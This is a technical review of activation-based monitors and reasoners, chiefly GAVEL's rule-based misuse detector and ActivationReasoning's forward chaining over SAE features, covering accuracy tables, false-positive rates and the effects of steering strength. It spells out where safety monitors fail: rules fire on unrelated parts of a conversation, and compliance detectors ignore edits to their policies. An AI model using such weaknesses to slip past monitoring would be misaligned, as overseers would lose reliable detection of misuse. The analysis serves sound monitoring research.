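GAVEL has detectors for 23 concepts. Some are instructions to the user, such as "click" or "buy". Others are things the model is doing, such as building trust or making threats, or topics such as taxation. GPT-4.1 wrote about 300 short texts for each concept. Rozenfeld and colleagues then prompted the monitored model to revise each text while thinking about the concept, and recorded its attention outputs from the middle and later layers. They trained a small recurrent network to turn these outputs into 23 probabilities for each token.

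A concept counts as present if its probability passes a threshold at any token in the conversation. The solver then checks nine rules, one for each kind of misuse. The rule for phishing (messages that trick people into giving away information) is:

Create content ∧ (Click ∨ Provide ∨ Personal information)

Here ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". "Provide" stands for telling someone to hand over information. GAVEL also has a more readable notation for rules, although the paper's version of this one has "grant", the name of a different detector, in place of "provide". With perfect detectors, the rule would treat four invented conversations as follows:

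| The model writes … | Create content | Click | Provide | Personal information | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An email telling bank customers to open a link and enter their password | true | true | true | true | Phishing |
| A poem about the sea | true | false | false | false | Allowed |
| A party invitation with "click here to reply" | true | true | false | false | Phishing |
| A poem, then steps for changing a phone setting, including "click Save" | true | true | false | false | Phishing |

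The rule is too broad, because the party invitation meets its conditions without being phishing. The last case arises because the conditions can be met in unrelated parts of the conversation. A shorter window would help, and GAVEL allows one, but Rozenfeld and colleagues typically used the whole conversation.

GAVEL can also score how strongly a rule applies. For conditions joined by "and", it takes the geometric mean of their probabilities. Two conditions at 0.9 and 0.4 give √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6, while 0.9 and 0.01 give about 0.09, so a single very unlikely condition makes the score low. GAVEL supports "not", but none of the nine rules uses it, so failing to detect a condition can make GAVEL miss a violation but can't make it report a false one.

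Rozenfeld and colleagues compared GAVEL with a classifier that learned to recognise the nine kinds of misuse directly from activations, without rules. Both monitored Mistral-7B. The table gives balanced accuracy as a fraction.

| Kind of misuse | Classifier without rules | GAVEL |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| SQL injection (malicious database commands) | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Encouraging delusions | 0.93 | 0.95 |
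| Anti-LGBTQ content | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Election propaganda | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| Racism | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Tax scams | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Romance scams | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Online shopping scams | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Average | 0.92 | 0.96 |

Most of GAVEL's advantage comes from phishing and elections. Over the other seven categories, both systems average about 0.96. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the rules, because the classifier learned from 9,000 whole conversations about misuse, while GAVEL learned from short texts about single concepts. A fairer test of the rules would be to train a classifier on GAVEL's 23 probabilities and see whether it does worse than the nine formulas.

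The harmless test conversations were on topics close to each kind of misuse, such as questions about ethnic cultures for the racism rule. GAVEL flagged at most 2% of them in any category, while the classifier flagged 7% on average and 35% for phishing. On UltraChat, a general collection of chats with an assistant, GAVEL flagged 8.8% and the classifier 3%. People often ask assistants to write something, which may satisfy the "Create content" condition that four of the nine rules share. On DialogSum, which contains everyday dialogues, GAVEL flagged 0.8% and the classifier none.

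Even the near-zero false-positive rates are not entirely reliable. The paper's main results show rates of zero for shopping scams and racism, but a separate comparison of activation types reports 14% and 9%, respectively, with the same kind of attention outputs.

The election rule flags any conversation in which the model creates content about electoral politics, so a neutral article about voter turnout meets both conditions. When Rozenfeld and colleagues gave GPT-4 the definitions behind the rules and asked it to judge the text, it flagged 30% of the harmless election conversations, while GAVEL flagged 1%. This may be because GAVEL's detectors are narrower than their names suggest, so they miss some neutral political writing and make the rule look more precise than it is. In most other categories, GPT-4 did about as well as GAVEL by reading the text alone.

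GPT-4.1 also wrote the training texts and the test conversations. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained spam detectors on a few real emails plus imitations by a language model. Doubling the number of examples this way improved detection, but multiplying it by 10 or 20 made detection worse, perhaps because the detectors learned the style of the generated emails. GAVEL's detectors may have learned GPT-4.1's style too, which would help explain why they did worse on UltraChat. Rozenfeld and colleagues also tried automatically generated rules on three outside datasets. These rules caught between 76% and 98% of the harmful examples, but the paper gives no false-positive rates.

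An explicit rule, whatever its accuracy, has the practical advantage that editing it changes the verdict. If someone deletes "Click" from the phishing rule, the party invitation passes. Learned detectors may not respond to such edits. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026), from Lexsi Labs, examined detectors that are supposed to check a model's output against a written policy. Deleting the relevant rule or swapping it for another left every detector's accuracy unchanged. One detector cited the right clause more than 90% of the time, but replacing that clause with a permissive one barely changed its verdict.

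### Found features and trained detectors

GAVEL's average of 0.96 and ActivationReasoning's 83% are not comparable, because Rozenfeld and colleagues generated test conversations to match their nine kinds of misuse, while Helff and colleagues had to fit categories others had defined. Tests that compare both kinds of detector on the same data provide better evidence. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial activations, so the true features are known. Probes trained on labels identified them with an average F1 of 0.974, against about 0.88 for the best SAE. This agrees with Kantamneni and colleagues' results on real models and shows that noisy labels can't fully explain the probes' advantage.

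A detector that uses only concept information can perform almost as well as one that also uses the original activation. *TRACE* (2026) describes a harmful-content detector for Qwen3-8B that assigns each activation to one of a learned set of concepts. On one test set, its F1 was 0.817 with the concept information alone and 0.835 with the original activation added. The concepts contributed little to accuracy, but people could inspect and steer them.

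Results also depend on how the methods are compared. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that SAE features can seem better than probes when only the features draw on every token of a text, and that much of this advantage disappears when the probes do so too. Rules of the form "active at any token" benefit from the whole text in the same way. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) found that classifiers for malicious prompts relied on accidental patterns in the training data even when they used SAE features.

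The concept behind a trained detector is chosen before the examples are collected, but an SAE feature is labeled after it is learned, so a rule that uses the feature depends on the label being right. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) test such labels in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*. A language model writes a description of each feature, then uses the description to predict how strongly the feature responds to 50 texts. They keep only features whose predicted and actual rankings of the texts have a correlation of at least 0.7.

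Their system recognises AI-generated text by adding up weighted features rather than applying a Boolean rule, but the same filter could screen the terms of a rule. On one test set of unfamiliar texts, the filter lowered the F1 score of ready-made SAE features from 88.9% to 80.9%. After further training of the SAEs on relevant texts, the filtered features reached 92.2%, compared with 75.2% for a fully fine-tuned language model. The fine-tuned model was better on familiar texts, at 98.0% against 91.0%.

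## Multi-step inference by forward chaining

The phishing and unsafe-text rules each end in a verdict. In ActivationReasoning's other experiments, the solver adds each conclusion to its list of true propositions, and that conclusion can then satisfy a condition of another rule. One detected concept can therefore lead to a conclusion several steps away, even if the SAE has no feature for that conclusion.

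### From scores to derived propositions

Helff and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a sentence about a failed selfie on the Golden Gate Bridge "in SF, USA". Their dictionary contains Bridge, San Francisco and USA, but no Golden Gate Bridge. Suppose each concept has a threshold of 2 and the three relevant words get these invented scores:

| Word | Bridge | San Francisco | USA |
|---|---|---|---|
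| "Bridge" | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| "SF" | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| "USA" | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Each concept passes its threshold at one word. The solver ignores the strengths and positions and treats Bridge, San Francisco and USA as true. It has to ignore the positions because no single word makes all three true. Averaging each concept's strength over the sentence wouldn't work here either, since the many zeros would pull every average below the threshold.

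The rule "if Bridge and San Francisco and USA, then Golden Gate Bridge" now applies. Another pass adds nothing, so the solver stops with three detected propositions and one derived one. Golden Gate Bridge has no features, score or threshold of its own and is on the list only because the rule added it, but it could be a condition in another rule, such as "if Golden Gate Bridge, then Suspension Bridge".

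Anthropic found a Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude, so this rule would be unnecessary with some SAEs. But no dictionary has a feature for every landmark, and a rule takes only one line to write. Like the phishing rule, this one can fire on unrelated mentions. A letter about the bridges of Prague would meet all three conditions if its writer mentioned coming from San Francisco, USA.

### A question with five hops

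PrOntoQA questions require longer chains. In the paper's example, the model has to decide whether the statement "Alex is not fast" is true, given 25 statements about Alex and various invented creatures. The solver receives this background already in logical form, as rules such as "if lempus, then vumpus". Even the facts about Alex are rules ("if Alex, then lempus"), so the chain can start once the system has recognised Alex in the question. It then runs as follows:

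| Pass | New propositions |
|---|---|
| 1 | dumpus, lempus |
| 2 | lorpus, not dull, orange, rompus, vumpus |
| 3 | muffled, shumpus, snowy, tumpus |
| 4 | impus, jompus, mean, shy |
| 5 | not temperate, sterpus, transparent, zumpus |
| 6 | brimpus, not fast, wooden, wumpus |
| 7 | floral |

An eighth pass adds nothing. The solver has derived "not fast", so the statement is true. The part of the derivation that matters is:

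Alex → lempus → vumpus → shumpus → impus → zumpus → not fast

The derivation takes five hops, counting from the given fact that Alex is a lempus. The solver derives "not fast" from a rule about zumpuses, not from the absence of "fast". None of the rules has "not" among its conditions, so the order in which the solver applies them doesn't matter.

The paper lists 24 rules for this example, and the solver uses all of them, although only six contribute to the answer. The list omits the twenty-fifth statement, "Every numpus is fast", but this doesn't affect the answer because nothing implies that Alex is a numpus. A language model that works through the text one step at a time has to choose which statements to follow. From "lempus" it could go to "orange", "rompus" or "vumpus", and if it chose "rompus", the chain would end at "muffled". Forward chaining follows every branch, which takes very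 little compute with 24 rules.

### Results on three tests

Helff and colleagues tested 2,000 PrOntoQA questions at each of three lengths, after using 500 other questions to find features for the concepts. Each version of Rail2Country has 300 test texts, and the model has to name one of 15 countries. The solver has a rule for each flag, such as "if blue and white and red, then France". It also needs the order of the colours, because the Dutch flag has the same three.

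ProverQA uses more natural language. In one problem, Snuggles is a cat and a good tracker, and any cat that is a good tracker will help its owner and receive rewards. The statement to judge, "Snuggles does not help her owner", is therefore false. A third answer, "uncertain", applies when neither the statement nor its negation follows. Helff and colleagues extracted all the propositions in the dataset and used them to find the features, so the results don't show how well the detectors would handle new propositions.

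On all three tests, the system used its conclusion to steer the model, which then gave the answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. "Sampled reasoning" means that an instruction-tuned version of the model wrote out its reasoning four times and the most common answer counted as its final answer.

| System | PrOntoQA, 1 hop | 3 hops | 5 hops | Rail2Country, named | Similes | ProverQA, easy | Medium | Hard |
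|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51 | 51 | 50 | 41 | 30 | 44 | 34 | 37 |
| – with ActivationReasoning | 95 | 96 | 95 | 75 | 63 | 93 | 91 | 71 |
| – with sampled reasoning | 92 | 83 | 71 | 91 | 84 | 75 | 64 | 43 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 49 | 48 | 48 | 35 | 26 | 39 | 30 | 26 |
| – with ActivationReasoning | 94 | 94 | 94 | 94 | 86 | 94 | 91 | 70 |
| – with sampled reasoning | 97 | 77 | 60 | 82 | 82 | 81 | 67 | 50 |
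| Llama-3.1-70B, instruction-tuned | 96 | 67 | 62 | 68 | 33 | 75 | 59 | 41 |
| Gemma-2-27B, instruction-tuned | 91 | 78 | 74 | 61 | 45 | 75 | 69 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | 97 | 74 | 66 | 83 | 69 | 81 | 65 | 46 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 80 | 76 | 64 | 84 | 60 | 66 | 59 | 44 |

The small base models do no better than guessing on PrOntoQA. The other comparison systems do well on one-hop questions but get worse as the chains get longer, while ActivationReasoning's accuracy barely changes. ActivationReasoning also does much better than the others on ProverQA, including on the hard problems.

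The Rail2Country results are less favourable to ActivationReasoning. Llama scored 91% on named colours and 84% on similes with sampled reasoning, but 75% and 63% with ActivationReasoning. These figures are in the appendix but not in the main results table. Gemma did better with ActivationReasoning, though by only about four percentage points on similes.

Helff and colleagues estimate that sampled reasoning took Llama about 11 million tokens, compared with about 2,000 for ActivationReasoning. On Rail2Country with named colours, the base model took 0.11 seconds per text, ActivationReasoning 0.37 seconds, a single written-out chain of reasoning 1.65 seconds and the DeepSeek model 15 seconds. Helff and colleagues call their system "only marginally slower" than the base model, but it took more than three times as long. It was still more than four times as fast as the single written-out chain.

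### How newer models compare

ActivationReasoning's 95% would no longer stand out, because the comparison models date from 2024 and early 2025 and newer ones have largely solved PrOntoQA. *Prove What You Can* (Canoğlu and Qara, 2026) tested five models, most of them small and cheap, on 200 five-hop questions. All five scored between 98% and 100% when asked to write out short reasoning without a solver. When asked for the answer alone, four scored 100% and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 76%.

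ProverQA's hard problems, which take six to nine steps, are still difficult for these five models. On a balanced sample of 210, the models scored 59% to 72% with written reasoning and 49% to 76% without it. ActivationReasoning's 70% is in the same range. None of the five is a flagship model, so the best current systems probably do better.

The format of the problems also matters. In *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) gave models the ProverQA premises in both ordinary language and logical notation. Qwen3-8B, which is about as large as the models in ActivationReasoning and can reason before it answers, was already close to the maximum score. After they trained it to write proofs that a program checks step by step, it scored 93% on the hard problems. The older Llama-3.1-8B scored only 36%, almost the same as in Helff and colleagues' experiment. This suggests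 that much of ActivationReasoning's lead comes from the age of its comparison models, since a newer model of similar size can do this kind of reasoning without a solver.

Training can also extend the length of the chains that a model can follow. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, trained models on artificial logic problems and measured how many training steps T they needed to reach 90% accuracy at reasoning depth D. The results closely fit

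T ∝ D^γ

The exponent γ was 1.05 for problems with only simple if-then rules, which are similar to PrOntoQA's, so doubling the depth roughly doubles the training needed. For problems that also used "and", "or", "not" and "for all", γ was 2.60, so doubling the depth multiplies the training needed by about six. Wang and colleagues conclude that failures on long chains are not inherent to the architecture of language models.

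A solver can still help newer models. Canoğlu and Qara had each model propose a proof, used a theorem prover to check the steps, and let the prover try to finish the problem if the model had answered "uncertain". This raised average accuracy on the hard ProverQA problems from 65% to 79%. The models' steps were mostly valid, but the models often stopped too early. Their chains were about half as long on problems they wrongly called uncertain as on problems they solved. Forward chaining avoids this mistake because the program keeps applying rules until nothing new follows.

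### How errors spread

If the rules are true, a solver adds no errors, so a conclusion's reliability depends on the detected facts behind it. Suppose a detector finds each concept 95% of the time when it is present. If a rule has three conditions, all of them present, and detection errors are independent, the detector will find all three 0.95³ ≈ 86% of the time. With ten conditions, it will find them all about 60% of the time.

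Errors may not be independent, especially if the detectors share SAE features. The three-condition rule would work 95% of the time if all the detectors failed together, and 85% of the time if no two failed at the same time. Independence is therefore close to the worst case for missed conditions.

In a chain, by contrast, every conclusion about Alex follows from one detected fact, that the question is about Alex. If the system detects this 95% of the time, each conclusion is available 95% of the time, regardless of the number of hops. A reasoner with an independent 5% chance of error at each hop would complete a five-hop chain only 77% of the time. Language models do lose accuracy in this way. On one proof task in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro got 98% of individual steps right but only 79% of whole proofs. GPT-5.2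 got 94% of whole proofs right.

We would expect ActivationReasoning's flat PrOntoQA results from this arithmetic. They show that the solver works, but extra hops hardly make the test harder for the system. The published PrOntoQA data stop at four or five hops, and *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) describes an extension to 64. Longer chains would challenge a language model much more than a solver that starts from the right fact.

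A chain's accuracy depends more on the number of separate detections than on the number of hops. It falls if each hop needs a newly detected fact. If each detection succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, a chain that needs one detected fact at the start and another at each of five hops reaches its conclusion only 0.95⁶ = 74% of the time.

Rules can also compensate for missed detections. With the two rules that lead from San Francisco to USA, the Golden Gate Bridge rule depends on only two detections, so its conclusion can be drawn 90% of the time instead of 86%.

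The rules also draw conclusions from false detections. A rule that joins conditions with "and" gives some protection, because several detectors have to be wrong at once. If three absent concepts each have an independent 5% chance of a false detection, all three will be detected together in only about one in 8,000 texts. But a single false fact at the start of a chain can have many consequences. If a system wrongly concluded that Alex was a lempus, the rules in the example would generate 20 further propositions. This couldn't happen in the PrOntoQA experiment, because the solver received the facts about Alex directly.

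Some false facts lead to contradictions. If the solver had the rule that every numpus is fast and the false fact that Alex is a numpus, its list would contain both "fast" and "not fast". Simple forward chaining would keep applying rules, and the system would need some way to choose between the two conclusions. In full classical logic, a prover can prove anything from a contradiction. Canoğlu and Qara traced 41 of their prover's 52 wrong changes on true-or-false problems to contradictory translations of the premises, for example when a model translated an exclusive "either … or" as one that allowed both.

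Rail2Country shows that errors can also arise after detection. On Llama, the selected features detected the named colours 100% of the time, yet a quarter of the answers were wrong. With ActivationReasoning, Llama got 5% of the Nigerian trains right and none of the Austrian ones. It scored 100% on the trains from Egypt and Spain without ActivationReasoning, but 35% with it.

The simile results for Gemma reflect several kinds of error. Its detectors usually missed "like a banana", and for Belgium, Romania and Spain, whose flags all contain yellow, accuracy was 25 to 30 points lower with similes than with named colours, as we would expect from missed colours. But accuracy also fell from 100% to 20% for Mongolia, whose flag in this dataset has only red and blue, even though the detectors recognised every simile for red. For Germany, it rose from 15% to 90%. Missed colours can't explain these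 changes. Other possible causes include falsely detected colours and the final step of returning the conclusion to the model, which is sensitive to the strength of steering.

### Limits and proposed extensions

Helff and colleagues describe the system as purely deductive, which means it can derive what its rules imply but can't propose a new rule or guess at a missing fact. Forward chaining through if-then rules also covers only part of deduction. Given "Alex is either a cat or a dog" and "Alex is not a cat", a person would conclude that Alex is a dog, but a simple forward chainer needs an extra rule to do so, such as "if not cat, then dog".

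This could be one reason scores on ProverQA drop from 91% on medium problems to about 70% on hard ones. Llama and Gemma have different SAEs and separately chosen features, but their scores on the hard problems are within about a point of each other, which suggests that something in the problems or the solver caused both drops. However, Helff and colleagues don't analyse these errors, and both sets of detectors may have had trouble with the same propositions.

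Another limit is that people have to supply the rules, or at least check them. This is easy for PrOntoQA and Rail2Country because the text contains everything the solver needs, but most real texts rely on background knowledge that nobody has written down. Helff and colleagues have not tested the system on open-ended reasoning, knowledge-intensive subjects or very long texts.

They expect it to handle long texts because memory and computation grow only in proportion to length, and because the distance between two words doesn't affect the solver. Detection may be a bigger problem, because every extra token is another chance for a false alarm. If each token independently had a one in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, an absent concept would be detected at least once in 63% of 1,000-token texts.

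The solver also treats every proposition as either true or false. A probabilistic solver could use uncertain detections and rules that are only usually right. Suppose the probability is 90% for Bridge, 80% for San Francisco and 100% for USA, and the Golden Gate Bridge rule is right 70% of the time. If these uncertainties are independent, the rule supports its conclusion with a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 × 1 × 0.7 ≈ 50%. The current system would count the conclusion as true if all three concepts passed their thresholds.

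Such a solver has to track which facts its inferences share. Suppose there is an 80% probability that the text is about San Francisco, and two rules lead from that fact to the same conclusion, each with an independent 75% chance of being right. Each route has a probability of 60%. Treating the routes as independent would give 1 − 0.4² = 84%, but both fail if the text isn't about San Francisco, so the correct figure is 0.8 × (1 − 0.25²) = 75%.

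Helff and colleagues name two existing programs, SLIPCOVER and ProbFOIL, that could provide probabilistic reasoning. They also suggest methods that learn rules from examples. Given texts about the Golden Gate Bridge and texts about the Bay Bridge to Oakland, such a method might learn to add a condition to the original rule, such as "not Oakland". Alternatively, a language model could propose rules from written descriptions, and the system could discard those that didn't fit the data. None of this would require retraining the language model or the SAE. However, a method that learned rules from faulty detections might fit the detectors' mistakes.

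Nobody appears to have published a version of ActivationReasoning with a probabilistic solver or learned rules. GAVEL has simpler forms of both, since it can score how strongly a rule applies and also tests automatically generated rules. But each score combines the conditions of a single rule and does not track uncertainty through a chain of rules.

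## Returning a derived conclusion to the model

When the solver stops, its conclusions are on a list outside the language model. That list is enough for a monitor such as GAVEL and for ActivationReasoning's safety test, which only checks whether Unsafe is on it. In the other three tests, ActivationReasoning steers the model towards the solver's answer.

### The steering formula

To steer towards a concept c, Helff and colleagues compute

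h′ = h + α · ‖h‖ · (D_c w) / ‖D_c‖

- h, h′ and α are the activation, the altered activation and the strength, as in the simpler formula h′ = h + αd. A negative α suppresses the concept.
- D_c holds the decoder directions of the concept's features, and w holds the weight of each feature. With a single feature, D_c w is just that feature's direction.
- ‖h‖ is the length of the activation, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Dividing by ‖D_c‖ and multiplying by ‖h‖ puts the push on the same scale as the activation.

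Suppose the activation h is (3, 4), which has length 5, and "True" has one feature with direction (0, 2), which has length 2. At strength α = 0.4, the push is 0.4 × 5 × (0, 2)/2 = (0, 2), so h′ = (3, 6). With one feature, α is the length of the push divided by the length of the activation.

The formula needs a direction for every conclusion. The solver can derive Golden Gate Bridge without a feature for it, but the system can't steer towards it until someone supplies a vector. In the PrOntoQA example, the solver derives "not fast", which matches the statement in the question, so the system steers towards "True". Helff and colleagues picked one direction for "True" and one for "False" by hand from the SAE decoder. They did the same for ProverQA, with "Uncertain" as a third option. For Rail2Country, they averaged the decoder directions of the top ten features for each country. Training a network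 to produce the vectors would avoid the manual search.

### Too weak and too strong

Helff and colleagues found that, of the settings they varied, their results were most sensitive to steering strength. The table shows the percentage of PrOntoQA questions that Gemma answered correctly.

| Strength α | 1 hop | 3 hops | 5 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 33 | 34 | 34 |
| 0.3 | 76 | 73 | 75 |
| 0.4 | 94 | 93 | 94 |
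| 0.5 | 78 | 77 | 77 |
| 0.6 | 34 | 34 | 35 |

A model that ignored the solver and picked "True" or "False" at random would get about 50%. To get 33% while always giving one of those answers, it would have to be wrong twice as often as it was right, and pushing it towards the right answer shouldn't have that effect. More likely, the model often wrote something else. If at least half of its "True" and "False" answers were correct, at least a third of its responses were neither. If all of them were correct, about two-thirds were neither.

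Helff and colleagues don't report what the model wrote in these cases. At low strengths, it may have continued the text in some other way, because it was a base model without instruction tuning and saw only the question, while the background facts went to the solver. At high strengths, its output may have become incoherent. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered Llama and Gemma models with SAE features and found the same two limits: weak steering had little effect, and strong steering made the text incoherent.

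The best strength for one task doesn't carry over to another, even though the formula adjusts for the length of the activation. These are the values Helff and colleagues used:

| Test | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Rail2Country, named colours | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Rail2Country, similes | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| ProverQA | 0.5 ("Uncertain": 4) | 10 |

A strength of 0.6 ruined Gemma's answers on PrOntoQA, but a strength of 10 worked on ProverQA. If the formula applies there as written, the added vector was ten times as long as the activation. In the two-dimensional example, adding it would turn (3, 4) into (3, 54), which points almost exactly in the "True" direction. The later layers would then have very little of the original activation at that token, and the model would be doing little more than converting a vector into a word.

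### Where the train answers go wrong

Although the system detected every named colour in Rail2Country, Llama still got a quarter of the answers wrong. Its errors, like Gemma's much rarer ones, are concentrated in a few countries:

| Country | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | 0% | 100% |
| Nigeria | 5% | 100% |
| Egypt | 35% | 100% |
| Spain | 35% | 100% |
| Germany | 75% | 15% |
| Ireland | 85% | 100% |
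| Netherlands | 90% | 95% |
| Argentina | 95% | 100% |
| Romania | 100% | 95% |
| Belgium, Bulgaria, France, Hungary, Italy, Mongolia | 100% | 100% |

The percentages are consistent with 20 texts per country. If that is the number, the first four countries account for 65 of Llama's 76 wrong answers. The rules were the same for both models, and Gemma made no mistakes on those four countries, so the rules alone can't explain the errors. Most of Llama's errors therefore probably arise after detection, when the system tries to make the model name the country. For example, the ten features behind the Austria vector may not have much to do with Austria.

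This is an inference, because Helff and colleagues don't report how often the solver itself reached the right country. The system may also have detected colours that weren't there, which could have led the solver to a second country.

Llama was right every time on Argentina, Egypt, Germany, Ireland and Spain without ActivationReasoning, but its accuracy on these five countries averaged 65% with it. Steering may not account for the whole drop, because the unsteered model had the list of flags in its prompt, while in the steered version the list went to the solver instead. The steered model had to rely on the vector and what it had already learned about flags.

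Germany accounts for nearly all of Gemma's errors with named colours. Gemma did much better on German trains with similes, where the strength was 0.75 instead of 0.8. The texts also differed, so the lower strength may not be the reason, but the PrOntoQA results show how much the strength can matter.

### How well SAE features steer

ActivationReasoning only needs to make the model produce a word or two. Steering a whole response is harder, and SAE features have a mixed record at it. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested whether steering could make models work a given concept into their answers to unrelated instructions. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer rated 0 on any of them scores 0 overall.

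The table shows averages over 500 concepts for the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B at layer 20, the layer ActivationReasoning uses. The detection score is the probability that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.940 | 1.075 |
| Vector trained for both detection and steering | 0.966 | 0.630 |
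| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | – | 0.602 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.955 | 0.322 |
| SAE feature whose label matches the concept | 0.631 | 0.191 |
| SAE feature chosen using labelled examples | 0.924 | 0.186 |

The last two rows matter most for ActivationReasoning, which also uses labelled examples to choose its features. Choosing features this way greatly improved detection but did not improve steering. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) offers an explanation. It distinguishes features that respond to a concept in the input from features that promote it in the output, and finds that the first kind steers poorly even when it looks relevant. A concept may therefore need different features for detection and steering, but Helff and colleagues' general formula uses the same set for both. *Enhancing SAE-based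 Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise reports that the features with the highest statistical scores for a behaviour are not the best for steering towards it.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that *AxBench* understated how well SAEs can steer. They matched the features of Gemma-2-9B to the topic tags on Stack Exchange posts, discarded features with little effect on the output, and tuned the steering strength for each feature. On several of the forums, the results were about as good as *AxBench*'s figure for LoRA, though worse than prompting. But they kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags, so the results show only that some SAE features steer well. A rule system requires more, because someone who writes a rule chooses the conclusion first and then needs a vector for it, and there may not be a good one.

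Each new conclusion would probably need its own steering strength too. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly they had to steer with each of 100 features in Gemma-2-2B to raise the model's refusal rate by ten percentage points. 88 of the features needed a strength between 2 and 10, and the other 12 didn't produce that increase even at 20. These strengths don't scale with the length of the activation, so they aren't comparable to Helff and colleagues'. At layer 20, about 24% of the steered outputs were too degenerate to score. Features whose decoder directions have close neighbours tended to need less strength, perhaps because steering with one also pushes the model towards the others. This relationship was strongest in Gemma-2-9B at layer 20, where the rank correlation was −0.55, enough to suggest which features to try first but not to set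 the strength.

Specific conclusions may be harder to convey to a model than broad ones. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, tested steering towards language features, sentiments and personality traits, and found that control often got worse as the target became more detailed. If the same is true of facts, steering a model towards the topic of bridges should be easier than steering it towards the claim that Alex is not fast.

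A capable model may also resist steering. When McKenzie and colleagues steered Llama-3.3-70B towards irrelevant topics, it interrupted itself in 3.8% of responses, saying something like "wait, that's not right", and then gave a better answer while the steering was still on. Instructing it to get back on track if it went off topic raised this to 14.8%. Without that instruction, the smaller models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, did this in less than 1% of responses. A derived conclusion would normally be relevant, so a model would be less likely to resist it, but a large model might do so if the conclusion contradicted its own reading of the text.

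### Steering towards a word or a meaning

A "True" vector could make the model treat the statement as true, or it could just make the model more likely to write the word "True". Results on PrOntoQA can't show which of these happens, because both produce the right answer.

In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering vectors carry an answer's meaning or its letter, using multiple-choice questions about social norms. They built the vectors from questions in which A meant "taboo", B meant "normal" and C meant "expected", then reassigned the letters without changing the vectors. The vector for "expected" still mostly steered the model towards C, rather than towards the letter that now meant "expected". With the original letters, steering shifted the model's preference between the two options by 4.63 on a log-probability scale. After the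 letters changed, the shift towards the old letter was still between 3.00 and 4.13, while the shift towards the intended meaning ranged from −0.97 to 2.18.

The preference for the old letter was weak halfway through the models and strong three-quarters of the way through. ActivationReasoning steers Llama in the later range, after layer 23 of 32, but steers Gemma about halfway through. The pattern also did not hold for vectors for moral judgements in another dataset, which followed the meaning. And Gao and colleagues used differences between average activations, not SAE features. Still, the same test would be easy to run on PrOntoQA by asking the model to answer "A" if the statement is true and "B" if it is false, then steering with the existing "True" vector.

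### Why not print the answer?

On PrOntoQA, the system has to determine whether the answer is "True" or "False" before it can choose a steering vector, so it could print that answer without steering the model. Printing would avoid failures caused by setting the steering strength to 0.6 instead of 0.4, and it might have avoided most of Llama's errors on Rail2Country.

Steering has no speed advantage either. ActivationReasoning takes longer than Llama alone, which Helff and colleagues attribute to running the SAE and the solver. They expect better engineering to reduce the extra time. A system that printed the solver's answers directly would also need the SAE and the solver, but it could stop the model after layer 23 and wouldn't have to generate any text.

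The best reason to return a conclusion to the model is that the model can use it in whatever it writes next. Given the conclusion "Golden Gate Bridge", a travel assistant might recommend a viewpoint, mention the fog and suggest a bus route, none of which is on the solver's list. Some conclusions also concern how the model should behave throughout a response, such as refusing a dangerous request while remaining polite. *The Logical Implication Steering Method for Conditional Interventions on Transformer Generation* (Kalajdzievski, 2025) describes a method for this kind of use, which builds an implication into a model so that the presence of a chosen concept brings about a chosen behaviour. Other researchers steer models towards kinds of reasoning step, such as checking an earlier result.

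Helff and colleagues haven't tested this advantage, since they scored only short answers or the detection of a concept. Results on short answers also don't reliably predict results on longer text. Gao and colleagues tested published steering vectors on two Llama 2 models and found that a vector for refusal strongly affected multiple-choice answers but did not increase refusals in open-ended responses. A vector for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) did the reverse.

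A proper test would also need to compare steering with the simpler method of adding the conclusion to the prompt, in a sentence like "This text is about the Golden Gate Bridge". The *AxBench* results suggest that this would often work better. Helff and colleagues gave instruction-tuned models the solver's rules in the prompt, and both Llama and Gemma stayed near 50% on PrOntoQA, but those models still had to apply the rules themselves. The missing comparison would have the solver do the reasoning and put only its conclusion in the prompt.

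## Order, roles and variables

In Rail2Country, Helff and colleagues print the rules for the French and Dutch flags as

blue ∧ white ∧ red → France

red ∧ white ∧ blue → Netherlands

In propositional logic these two conditions are identical, because "A and B" is true exactly when "B and A" is. A solver that applied the rules as printed would classify either train as both French and Dutch. Repeating a colour makes no difference either, so Austria's condition, "red and white and red", means the same as "red and white", and a French train would count as Austrian too. The table shows what the solver would conclude about each train if it ignored order and treated gold and yellow as different colours.

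| Train from | Countries the solver would conclude |
|---|---|
| France or the Netherlands | France, Netherlands, Argentina, Austria, Mongolia |
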